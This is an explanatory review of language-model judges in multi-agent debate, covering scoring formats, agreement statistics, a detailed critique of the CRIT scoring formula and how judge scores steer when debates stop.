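# Language models as judges of argument logic and source credibility in multi-agent debate

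## What does a model judge grade in a debate, and what is the grade for?

In a multi-agent debate, two or more large language models answer the same question, read one another's arguments and revise their answers over several rounds. Many debate systems add a model judge, a language model that scores, compares or criticises what the debaters write. The judge may grade how coherent an argument is and how credible its sources are. The system can report the grade at the end, use it to steer the debate, or return it to the debaters as feedback.

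Debate systems with model judges draw on two lines of research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The aim was to supervise AI on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. In the paper's first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When it saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used no judge. Copies of one model answered a question, read each other's answers and answered again. With three copies and two rounds, 81.8% of arithmetic answers were correct, compared with 67.0% for one copy alone and 69.0% for a simple majority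 vote.

*MADA-RL* (2026) distinguishes deliberative debate from adversarial debate before a judge. Systems that grade arguments during the debate use elements of both. In *SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024), two models argue opposite sides under a human moderator, while other models rate the arguments and their sources.

### A debate, round by round

In an invented example, a town has a stone bridge and an iron bridge, and two debaters must say which of the bridges now standing is older. In round one, each debater sees only the question. Debater A answers that the stone bridge is older, because the county register dates it to 1820 and the iron bridge opened in 1845. Debater B answers that the iron bridge is older because, according to a local history, a flood destroyed the stone bridge and the town finished rebuilding it in 1852.

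Between rounds, an ordinary program pastes each debater's answer into the other's next prompt, with an instruction to consider it and give an updated answer. In round two, B can reply that the register's entry describes the bridge the flood destroyed, and A can defend the register or concede. The program repeats the exchange until the answers match or the debate reaches its round limit.

Du and colleagues include a real debate about an arithmetic problem involving a treasure chest. One copy of the model answered 225 gems and the other answered 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy fixed one of its mistakes but repeated another, and changed its answer to 560. In the next round it reached the correct answer, 595.

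The outcome of a debate depends a good deal on when each model reads the others' answers. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, with a limit of four rounds. When two models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models answered in turn, with later models reading the earlier answers first, GPT-4.1 became one of the more conforming models. Consensus at the end of a debate is therefore weak evidence that any model won the argument.

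### Three forms of judging

The simplest judge reads one argument and returns a number, a method researchers call pointwise scoring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells the judge to rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to write out its reasoning before the score. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 and forbids any explanation. Both prompts combine several qualities into one integer, so a clear but inaccurate answer can get the same score as an accurate but muddled one. If the right answer is known, the prompt can include it as a reference.

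A pairwise judge reads two arguments and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each argument a strength and predicts

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that best match the judge's choices. People tend to find choosing easier than scoring. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reviews an experiment in which attorneys' pairwise choices recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely recovered it. But a comparison only shows which argument is better, and both may be poor.

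A rubric breaks the grade into named criteria. The judge in *BenGER* (2026) marks answers to German law problems on ten criteria, including whether the result is correct and how well the answer applies the law to the facts. A student who reasons well to a wrong result therefore gets credit for the reasoning. A rubric also brings its own distortions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that models treat the list of possible scores rather like a multiple-choice question and favour options at particular positions.

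### What a high grade might mean

Neither debater knows that the date in the local history is a misprint. The flood happened and the town did rebuild the stone bridge, but it finished in 1842. That makes the stone bridge three years older than the iron one, so A has the right answer and B the wrong one. Which argument deserves the higher grade depends on what the grade is supposed to measure.

Start with logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. One of its examples runs: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. That is valid. So are both bridge arguments, once somebody writes out the unstated premises. If the standing stone bridge dates from 1852 and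 the iron one from 1845, the iron one must be older. (The "validity" scores in debate systems are looser than this. They put a number on how strongly a reason supports a claim, as in CRIT, a 2023 prompt procedure that Chang's judges use.)

The standing bridge dates from neither 1820 nor 1852, so both debaters' arguments have a false premise. Both are valid but unsound, though A's conclusion is still true.

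A judge can also grade reasonableness, which is how well the reasons given support the claim, whether or not the claim is true. B does better on this measure, because B's argument accounts for the register while A never answers the point about the flood. A judge that sees only the transcript should therefore grade B higher for support. Chang chooses to rate "reasonableness" over "truth" because many debate topics, such as whether Elon Musk should have bought Twitter, have no agreed truth to check against. The question about the bridges does have a true answer, and a judge grading reasonableness would give the higher grade to B, who is wrong.

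Persuasiveness is an argument's effect on its audience. If B adds a vivid sentence about townspeople watching the arches go under, it may well win readers over even though it has no bearing on the date. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This measure would be pointless if persuasion and accuracy always went together.

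The last candidate is simply whether the final answer is correct. By that standard A wins, for reasons that do not hold up.

Argumentation theory has its own terms for some of what a judge grades. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) sorted the older theories into a scheme that researchers still use. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reprints the scheme's main definitions. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. "Acceptable" means rationally worthy of belief, and is used instead of "true" because truth is often unclear. Argumentation is effective if it persuades its audience, and reasonable if it helps to settle the issue in a way the audience can accept. Chang's "reasonableness" is closer to cogency in this scheme,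 which is easy to miss when comparing papers.

People have trouble grading these qualities separately, even though they are defined as distinct. When three annotators scored 304 short arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues, cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two scores always rose and fell together. Good logic may make an argument more persuasive, or annotators may form one overall impression and use it to score every quality. We can't tell which from the correlation alone, and the same uncertainty applies when a model gives an argument 8 for logic and 8 for style.

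### Grading the sources

Both debaters lean on a source, and "is it a good source?" hides four checks.

- Does the source exist? Language models sometimes invent plausible titles, and no amount of reading the argument will reveal it.
- Does it contain what the debater claims? This is citation support. The local history does give 1852, so B passes. The register records a bridge at that spot in 1820 and nothing about whether it survived, so A takes more from the entry than is in it.
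- Is it credible on this matter? A county register is a good authority on when the county paid for a bridge and a poor one on flood damage. Credibility attaches to a source and a subject together.
- Is it independent of the other sources? Suppose B adds a tourist website that also gives 1852. If the website copied the date from the local history, B has two citations and one piece of evidence.

B's history can pass the first three checks and still be wrong, because a careful book can contain a misprint. An independent record of the rebuilding would expose the misprint, but the website would not. Chang's procedure gives each reason a single number for source credibility, so a reader can't tell which check a low number reflects. Wachsmuth and colleagues list "credibility" under persuasion, as something that makes the author worthy of belief. Citing several references confidently can make an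 author seem worthy of belief to a reader who hasn't opened any of them.

### What the grade is for

Say the judge gives A's argument 4 out of 10 and B's argument 8. A system can do several things with those numbers.

- It can treat them as a final verdict. The iron bridge wins, and the system returns a wrong answer.
- It can use them as a rule for stopping. A prompt in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) has the judge either continue the debate, explaining what information is missing, or end it and state a probability for each answer.
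- It can filter, dropping A's argument and passing on only B's.
- It can weight the answers. If a third debater also backs the stone bridge and also scores 4, a plain vote favours the stone bridge two to one, while the weighted vote is a tie at 8 against 8.
- It can return a written critique. "The register may describe an earlier bridge" would send A to look for a rebuilding date. "You have one source for 1852" might lead B to the misprint.

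The critique is the only item on the list that a debater can act on. Debater B would take a score of 8 to mean that its argument needs no changes.

A judge's verdict can also serve as a reward in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, study weaker models that judge the answers of stronger ones, with a critic that agrees or disagrees with each answer. They point out that accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning in the trained model, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Their transcripts also show that a judge can reach a verdict without checking the answer for itself. In two of the five pairings they tested, the rate at which the judge did its own check fell by tens of percentage points once the critic joined. Those judges summarised the critic's objection instead of verifying it.

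### Agreement between judges

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows two ideas from measurement in the social sciences that help assess whether a grade is any good. Consistency, which the paper calls reliability, means getting the same score when nothing relevant has changed, and random error reduces it. Measurement validity, which is unrelated to logical validity, means that the score captures what it is meant to capture, and systematic error reduces it. The paper argues that research on model judges has mostly examined consistency and left measurement validity underexplored.

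To measure agreement, the obvious start is to count matches, but some matches come by luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two people label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six. One of them uses the label 1 twice, the other four times. Two people labelling at random at those rates would both choose 0 on 48% of items and both choose 1 on 8%, so luck alone yields 56%. Cohen's kappa, which *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

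kappa = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.09.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 60 per cent agreement was barely better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the same ten items, it is 0.095. It works with any number of judges, even when some scores are missing, and it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, prefer it to kappa, partly because kappa can be lower when two raters use each category as often as each other. Analysts commonly want an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

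Rank correlation measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the items, regardless of the scores they give. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the invented example below, three judges score six arguments from 1 to 10.

| Argument | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z | Final answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 | no |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | no |
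| 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 | no |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | yes |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | yes |

Judge Z always scores two points lower than Judge X. Their kappa is −0.09 because they never give the same score. Their alpha is 0.68 if it accounts for the size of each gap, and their rank correlation is a perfect 1. A paper could report any of the three, so it helps to check which one it used. Only the order of the scores matters for choosing the best argument, but the two-point gap matters a lot for a rule such as "stop when the score reaches 7".

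Judges X and Y agree perfectly on every statistic, and both rank all the wrong answers highest. If the grade was meant to identify correct answers, it is useless or misleading. If it was meant to measure how well each answer was supported, the table doesn't show whether it succeeded, since wrong answers sometimes come with better arguments, as B's did. Perfect agreement is unsurprising if X and Y are copies of one model, or if both read the misprinted date and had no other record. Hayes and Krippendorff require raters to work independently, and two judges with the same training and blind spots meet that condition only formally.

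Real judges show a milder version of this gap. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had twelve models choose the better of two arguments, three times per pair. The models were consistent, with repeated choices differing in fewer than 7.75% of cases. But the best model's agreement with human choices had a kappa of only 0.493, and its rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.327 to 0.477, depending on the statistic.

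Some of that shortfall may be due to unreliable human labels. Only one crowdworker labelled each pair, so it is unknown how far a second would have agreed. When seven researchers applied Wachsmuth and colleagues' scheme to 20 comments, their agreement (alpha) did not exceed 0.22 on any quality. Three of them agreed more with clearer guidelines, but even the two who agreed most reached only 0.51 on overall quality.

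Agreement with human graders can also mislead. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* describes a Thai bar-exam study in which three examiners disagreed about how to mark an answer on a point the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. Counting those 22 as independent votes would badly overstate the evidence for the majority's reading.

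## How does a model turn an argument into a score?

The bridge example gave scores of 4 and 8 without explaining how they were produced. Such scores depend on the prompts that produce them and the formula that combines them. CRIT (Critical Reading Inquisitive Template) is a good procedure to examine because its prompts and formula are both published. *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* (Chang, 2023) presents it as a way to grade research, opinion and news articles with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It was later used in debates.

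### The steps of CRIT

CRIT puts a series of questions to the model about a single document.

1. Find the claim. The prompt asks for the document's conclusion and adds a hint that it may be in the last paragraph, near a word such as "therefore". Chang suggests asking in several different wordings, much as the members of a thesis committee would.
2. Find the reasons. These can be theories, evidence or opinions.
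3. Question each reason. The model names the evidence behind it and says whether that evidence is a theory, an opinion, statistics or a claim from another source. If it is a claim from another source, CRIT starts again on that source. The model then gives two ratings from 1 to 10, one for how strongly the reason supports the claim (argument validity) and one for source credibility.
4. Find counter-reasons. One prompt asks for an attack on the weakest reasons. Another leaves the reasons out, so that the model may bring up something the document never mentioned.
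5. Rate the counter-reasons in the same way.
6. Combine the ratings into one score.
7. Ask the model to justify each rating.
8. Ask how the argument would fare in another setting, for instance in Asia instead of Europe. This is an exercise for students and doesn't change the score.

A user can send the prompts one at a time or all together. Chang found little difference on short documents, but on long articles the model gave clearer and better organised answers when it got them one at a time.

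The formula for step 6 is

score = sum of (validity × credibility) over all reasons and counter-reasons / number of reasons and counter-reasons,

with a rating of 8 counting as 0.8. Multiplying the two ratings makes sense. A reason from a worthless source should count for little, however well it would support the claim if it were true, and an impeccable source is no help if the reason has no bearing on the claim. A reason with ratings of 10 and 2 contributes only 0.2, whichever way round they are.

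The most ambitious idea in the procedure is in step 3, where CRIT calls itself to grade a source's own argument. In the bridge debate, B's date of 1852 comes from a local history, so CRIT would fetch the book and grade the author's case for the date. That case would be stronger if it cited an account from the builders than if it only asserted the date. *TRACE*, a 2026 paper that restates the steps of CRIT as questions, describes this step as an audit of the whole chain of sources. But in the published pseudo-code, CRIT returns one number when it calls itself, while the line that makes the call needs two, a validity and a credibility.

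An easy way to fill the gap is to use the returned number as the source's credibility and ask about validity separately. How well the historian argues for 1852 affects whether to believe the date, but not whether the date, if right, makes the iron bridge older. An implementer would also need to limit the search depth, since most sources rely on other sources.

### A worked example

Chang tested CRIT on a short passage from a critical-thinking textbook, which argues that the law should regulate advertising aimed at children. GPT-3 identified the claim, listed three supporting reasons, and gave one counterargument when asked to counter the weakest reason.

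| Reason | Validity | Credibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies blur the line between shows and ads, so children transfer their affection for a character to the product | 8 | 8 | 0.64 |
| Children may not tell shows from ads, or understand that the products cost money | 9 | 9 | 0.81 |
| The ads often promote unhealthy food | 9 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Counter-reason: regulation is difficult to put into practice | 6 | 6 | 0.36 |

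The reported total is 75%, which Chang considers high. It comes from the first three rows alone:

(0.64 + 0.81 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.753.

Chang explains that the counter-reason dropped out because its validity was low. But the printed formula has no rule for dropping reasons, and 6 out of 10 isn't obviously low.

The total also depends on which reasons the model lists. GPT-3 left out one of the passage's reasons, that rules already exist for tobacco and alcohol advertising aimed at children. If it had listed this precedent and rated it 7 for validity and 7 for credibility, the total would have dropped to 69%, even though the precedent helps the case. The total is an average, so any reason that scores below it lowers it. Deleting only the first reason from the passage would have raised the total to 81%.

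### Why a strong rebuttal raises the score

With the counter-reason included, as the printed formula requires, the total is

(0.64 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.655.

The total rises as the objection gets stronger, when it should fall. The drop from 75% to 65.5% looks plausible because an objection should weaken a claim, but a perfect objection, rated 10 for validity and 10 for credibility, would bring the total to 3.26 / 4, or 81.5%, which is higher than with no objection at all. The weakest possible objection, rated 1 and 1, does the most damage and lowers the total to 57%.

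The cause is a sign error in the formula, which adds objections to the total as if they supported the claim. An objection therefore lowers the score only when it is weaker than the average of everything else.

A literal reading of the prompts would avoid this. Step 5 reuses the question from step 3 with the counter-reason in place of the reason, so the model would rate how strongly an objection supports the claim it attacks. A strong objection would then get a 1 and lower the total, but so would an irrelevant remark. Chang's example doesn't follow this reading, because a low rating there marks a weak objection that can be set aside.

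A simple repair is to average the two sides separately and subtract:

score = average product of the reasons − average product of the counter-reasons.

The score now ranges from almost −1 to almost 1 and is negative when the objections are stronger than the reasons. The table compares the two formulas on the advertising passage.

| Ratings of the counter-reason | Printed formula | Averages subtracted |
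|---|---|---|
| No counter-reason | 75% | 75% |
| 1 and 1 | 57% | 74% |
| 6 and 6 | 65.5% | 39% |
| 10 and 10 | 81.5% | −25% |

The results in the second column change in the right direction. They are also compatible with the pseudo-code, which specifies a "weighted sum" without giving the weights, so an implementer could make the weights for counter-reasons negative.

Subtraction is still crude, because objections affect an argument in different ways. B's point that the register may describe an earlier bridge attacks the step from A's reason to A's claim, so the judge should lower the validity of that reason, perhaps from 8 to 2, rather than keep the 8 and subtract something elsewhere. GPT-3 offered "Regulation is difficult in practice" when asked to attack the first of three reasons about children, but this objection leaves all three intact and gives a separate ground for rejecting the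 conclusion. Other objections should be decisive on their own. If a dated photograph showed the finished stone bridge in 1843, B's claim would be false however many books supported it, and a high average score for B's reasons should not change that verdict.

The problem gets worse in a live debate. *EVINCE* (Chang, 2024) applies CRIT to two debaters and enters each one's arguments as the other's counter-reasons, so both scores draw on the same pool. If A's only reason has a product of 0.3 and B's has 0.7, the printed formula gives both debaters the same grade, (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.5. The September 2026 revision of the paper still prints the 2023 pseudo-code without stating the weights. In the SocraSynth debates, however, the two sides got different totals, such as 39 and 32 from GPT-4, so Chang's judges there evidently scored each side separately.

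### Credibility ratings for sources that aren't there

In every row of the advertising example, the validity score equals the credibility score. That would be a coincidence in any passage, and it is stranger here because the passage cites no study, expert or document. GPT-3 still gave the passage's sources 8 or 9 out of 10 and described them as strong.

The prompt is partly responsible for these credibility scores, because it requires a number between 1 and 10 and has no option for reporting that there is no source. Step 3, which calls for the evidence and its type before the ratings, should have exposed the missing source, but the dialogue that Chang prints goes straight from listing the reasons to rating them. It is unclear what the credibility scores measured. GPT-3 may have repeated its validity rating, or a single favourable impression may have produced both.

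Either way, the formula in effect squares one judgement. A reason the model rates 8 contributes 64%, and one it rates 5 contributes 25%. The passage's 75% corresponds to ratings of about 8.7, which is more than three quarters of the way up the model's scale.

Chang writes that the reliability of the credibility ratings "remains to be validated" and sees them as a possible alert for unreliable sources. In another test, GPT-3 had to name the world's tallest building and rate three references for the answer. It gave "high" to the building's official website and to the Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat, and "medium" to World Atlas. Those are reasonable guesses about reputation. A footnote suggests computing credibility with something like PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages, which scores a page by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from high-scoring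 pages. That would bring in evidence from outside the model, but it would also favour a popular tourist website over a county register that nobody links to.

### From a product to an average

CRIT kept its name over the next two years, but its criteria changed. In *Uncovering Biases with Reflective Large Language Models*, Chang (2024) has CRIT assess logical coherence, the credibility of the evidence and relevance to the topic. Credibility now means that verifiable evidence must back the claims. This is a requirement on the argument, and it no longer covers whether the source deserves belief.

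By 2025 the word had gone too. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, use CRIT inside MACI, a system that controls which arguments enter a debate and how aggressively the debaters challenge one another. The judge scores each argument from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

- evidence support: passages that the argument cites back its claims;
- logical coherence: the reasoning is valid and doesn't contradict itself;
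- query relevance: the argument addresses the task directly.

According to the paper's appendix, each criterion has a weight of one third, and the system averages the results from three judges by default. The appendix lists relevance as the third criterion, but the main text lists "reasoning depth", which is quite different because a long chain of reasoning can be deep but irrelevant.

The paper's example is a medical argument. A debater claims that pain in the small joints on both sides of the body favours chikungunya over dengue (both are viral diseases that mosquitoes spread). It cites guidelines from the CDC, the US public health agency, and reasons that joint pain is more severe and lasts longer in chikungunya. The judge gives 0.90 for evidence, 0.85 for logic and 1.00 for relevance, so the composite is

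(0.90 + 0.85 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.92.

Next to the 0.90, the judge notes that the argument cites an authoritative source, so credibility is again part of the score, under another heading. The example prompt names the CDC guidelines but doesn't quote them. A judge that sees only the name can tell that the CDC is a respectable body, but not whether the guidelines support the claim about small joints. In MACI's full protocol, the judges see the cited passages, so they could check this, but the evidence rating would still mix credibility with citation support.

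The new version is clearly better in one respect, because a judge that followed the definition of evidence support would have to mark down the advertising passage for citing nothing. Under the 2023 prompts, the passage received an 8 and two 9s.

When scores are averaged instead of multiplied, however, high scores can make up for a very low one. Suppose the judge discovered that the CDC guidelines in the example didn't exist and gave 0 for evidence. The composite would still be 0.62 because of the good logic and perfect relevance. Under the 2023 formula, which multiplies, a validity of 8.5 and the minimum credibility of 1 would give 8.5%. MACI initially admits arguments to the debate record if they score at least 0.30, a threshold that can rise later. An entirely relevant argument with no evidence and no logic scores 0.33, which is enough to pass the initial threshold. It might still fail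 at a second gate, which uses text similarity to measure how closely the cited passages match the task.

Chang and Chang still mention opposing reasons when they describe what the judge receives, but the composite score no longer has a term for them, and the judges don't see the opponent's text. This removes the sign error, so a strong rebuttal can no longer raise the score of the claim it attacks, but it can't lower that score either. In the bridge debate, A could ignore the flood in every round without losing points, because a judge that reads only A's argument can't know that B brought it up.

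It is also unknown how well the new scores match expert opinion. Chang and Chang leave a systematic comparison with human experts to future work.

### Other rubrics

In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), a judge scores each debater from 0 to 5 on eight criteria and adds up the results, for a maximum of 40. The criteria are factual grounding, logical structure, evidence quality, clarity, relevance of the premises, sufficiency of the premises, handling of counterarguments and specificity. The prompt describes every point on every scale, which gives the judge much more guidance than "rate from 1 to 10". For evidence, a 5 means specific citations, precise examples and quantitative data, while a 2 means vague references.

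The way this rubric deals with counterarguments is the neatest of the lot. Answering objections is a merit of the debater who does it, so a strong objection that goes unanswered costs points, and nobody has to combine two sides in one formula. But it doesn't cost many. A debater who ignores every objection should get a 1 on that scale and lose 4 points out of 40. (One who is "unaware" of them gets a 0. How a judge is to tell the two apart from the text isn't clear.)

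Being specific earns many more points. Three separate headings, together worth 15 of the 40 points, reward specific facts, specific citations and precise details. An invented reference with a page number could score well on at least two of them. The scale for factual grounding requires accurate facts, but the judge's prompt contains only the debaters' text, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training.

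When three copies of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, debated general-knowledge questions, the judge's protocol reached 67.2% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for stopping at the first majority. Bilgin and colleagues attribute the gain to the judge, GPT-5-mini, being a stronger model than the debaters. The judge may have recognised better arguments or known more of the answers, which makes the results harder to interpret.

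*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument 1 to 3 points each for following instructions, quality of justification and grounding in evidence. The total is between 3 and 9, but it becomes 0 if the judge finds a critical failure, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction. The chikungunya argument with a made-up guideline would therefore score 0, whereas an average gives it 0.62. This seems the right way to treat invented evidence, provided that the judge notices it. However, a single yes-or-no decision can move an argument from 9 to 0, so a false alarm does as much harm as a correct detection does good. A third of the ordinary score also depends on following instructions, and breaking out of an assigned role counts as a critical failure, though neither has much to do with whether the argument is sound.

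A judge can also decide a debate without grading the argument. In one of Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the debate is about a puzzle from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Their prompt tells the judge to decide only whether the proposed grid is correct and whether the critic was right to accept or reject it. The judge must derive the rule for itself, without counting confidence, rhetoric or concessions as evidence or settling for a plausible story. One confirmed mismatch settles the matter. This works because the puzzle comes with examples to check against, whereas the question of whether to regulate advertising to children has nothing similar.

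| Procedure | How the parts combine | Where the source comes in | Where counterarguments come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIT, 2023 | Validity times credibility, averaged | Its own rating | Added like reasons |
| CRIT in MACI, 2025 | Average of three criteria | Under evidence support | Nowhere |
| Bilgin and colleagues | Sum of eight criteria | Under evidence quality | As credit for answering them |
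| Keramati and colleagues | Sum of three criteria, or 0 after a critical failure | Under evidence grounding; invented evidence gives 0 | No criterion of their own |

### What one number leaves out

A program can use a single number directly to stop, filter or weight a debate, which it can't do with a paragraph of criticism.

But very different arguments can still get the same total when the criteria are scored separately. The chikungunya argument with the invented guideline came to 0.62. An argument with genuine evidence but very poor logic, scored 0.90, 0.10 and 0.85, also comes to 0.62. The first debater needs a real source and the second needs to rethink the inference, but neither could learn that from the total.

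The choice of weights matters more than the one line it usually gets would suggest. In the invented scores below, argument P scores higher on evidence and argument Q scores higher on logic.

| Argument | Evidence | Logic | Relevance | Equal weights | Logic counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

P wins with equal weights, but Q wins if logic counts twice as much as each of the other criteria, even though the judge's observations are the same. Equal weights are also a value judgment, because they treat staying on topic as exactly as important as reasoning correctly.

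A single score also doesn't show how the reasons depend on each other. B's case for the iron bridge has three parts: a flood destroyed the stone bridge, the town finished rebuilding it in 1852, and the iron bridge opened in 1845. Suppose the first and third have products of 0.81, and the 1852 date has 0.09 because someone has spotted the misprint. B's argument then fails, because it needs all three parts, yet CRIT's average is a middling 0.57. For an argument like this, the lowest product is a better guide than the average.

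Independent reasons call for the opposite correction, since each one should make the claim more secure. If the products in the advertising example were the probabilities that each reason is enough to establish the claim, and if the reasons were independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds would be

1 − (0.36 × 0.19 × 0.19) = 0.987.

That is far above CRIT's 75%, and too high. The first two reasons make almost the same point, that children confuse the shows with the ads, so counting them separately counts some of the evidence twice. Before choosing a formula, a judge would have to work out which reasons depend on one another, which overlap and which are independent, but none of the four procedures in the table above includes this step.

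Much of the loss is avoidable, because the judge produces the details before a program adds them up. Step 7 of CRIT requires a justification for every rating, and MACI's judges return a short one with each score. A system can use the total for its thresholds and weights and still pass the separate ratings and the objections on to the debaters. A debater rated 0 for evidence and 0.85 for logic would then know to start with the evidence.

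## How is the score used to steer a debate?

In Chang's systems, a program uses the total score to decide when the debate ends, which arguments stay in the record and how much each debater's answer counts. The debaters mostly don't see their ratings.

The program also sets the contentiousness, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how aggressively debaters are instructed to challenge each other. For SocraSynth, Chang had GPT-4 discuss gene editing at five settings. At 0.9 it objected strongly, with phrases such as "should NOT be allowed". At 0.5 it gave the pros and cons equal weight, and at 0 it praised a "groundbreaking advance". The setting therefore changes the position a model takes as well as its tone. In another test, a debater who had argued for regulating language models questioned outside oversight at 0.3 and suggested industry certification instead. So when two debaters agree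 at the end, they may just be following the instruction to agree.

### Stopping when the score drops

SocraSynth starts a debate between two models with the contentiousness set to 0.9. The models make opening arguments and then rebut each other in rounds. Before each round, the program divides the contentiousness by 1.2, and after each round, CRIT scores the debate so far. The rebuttals continue as long as the contentiousness is above 0.1 and the score has not dropped since the previous round. Then both models make closing statements.

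The limit on contentiousness would allow 12 rounds of rebuttals, but the debate will usually end much sooner because it continues only while the score rises. Suppose the quality of the debate never changes and the scores differ only because of random noise. Three different scores can come in six equally likely orders, and only one rises throughout, so the debate gets past its third score one time in six. It stops after 2.7 rounds on average, and its chance of reaching the twelfth is about one in 40 million.

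These odds depend only on the order of the scores, and a little noise shuffles that order as thoroughly as a lot of noise, so a more precise judge wouldn't change them. Coarse scores help somewhat, because a tie doesn't count as a drop. If the judge picked at random from five whole numbers, a run of three scores would have no drop 28% of the time.

Stopping is reasonable if quality has levelled off, but the rule also stops debates that are still improving. If each round improves the debate by as much as the typical error in one score (one standard deviation, with normally distributed errors), any two neighbouring scores will still show a drop 24% of the time. Ignoring drops smaller than the usual noise, or waiting for two drops in a row, would prevent many of these false stops.

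Even a perfect judge would leave another problem. CRIT scores the proposal that one side defends, taking both sides' arguments into account. When the opponent finds a serious objection the score ought to fall, and the program would then end the rebuttals just as the proposer has something to answer. (With the printed CRIT formula, which counts strong objections as support, the score might rise and the debate would continue for the wrong reason.)

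### One debate, three judges

In Chang's main example, a human moderator seems to have decided when to stop the debate. The moderator ran three to five rounds and then asked both debaters whether they had made all their points. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4. Agent A argued for regulating the use of language models in academic research, and Agent B argued against it. They agreed on five topics to debate, such as data privacy and the oversight of academic work.

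Three OpenAI models then scored each side from 1 to 10 on every topic, once with A making the argument and B countering it, and once with the roles swapped.

| Judge | A argues, B counters | B argues, A counters |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | A 37, B 32 | A 38, B 38 |
| GPT-3.5 | A 36, B 33 | A 39, B 36 |
| GPT-4 | A 39, B 32 | A 38, B 33 |

After the swap of roles, text-davinci-003 scored the debate as a tie, although Chang writes that A won with all three judges in both arrangements and that this supports confidence in CRIT. The model's scores on individual topics also changed. On data privacy, it gave B 5 points in the first arrangement and 9 in the second, a large change for a swap of roles.

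The paper also states that the judges are different models from the debaters, yet GPT-4 judged a debate between two copies of GPT-4. A bias towards GPT-4's style wouldn't necessarily favour either copy, since it would help both. Bias towards one of the conclusions is a more serious concern. Agent A supported regulation in both arrangements, so a judge biased towards regulation would favour A both times, and swapping the roles can't reveal this. The three judges also come from one company, so their judgments aren't independent.

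### Weighting the answers

In EVINCE, each debater gives probabilities along with its arguments, for instance a list of the likeliest diseases with a percentage for each. One model goes first, and the other sees its list and attacks it. Another round follows only if all these conditions hold:

- the CRIT score hasn't fallen;
- the two lists of probabilities haven't moved further apart;
- the mutual information, which measures how well one model's answers predict the other's, hasn't fallen;
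- the distance between the lists is still changing by more than a small tolerance;
- the debate hasn't reached its round limit.

Each added condition gives a debate another way to stop by chance. If the score, the distance and the mutual information were all flat and independently noisy, a debate would pass all three tests and continue one time in eight. The condition on distance is also odd for a system that is supposed to explore alternatives, because a debater who finds a good reason to doubt a shared diagnosis and lowers its probability ends the debate.

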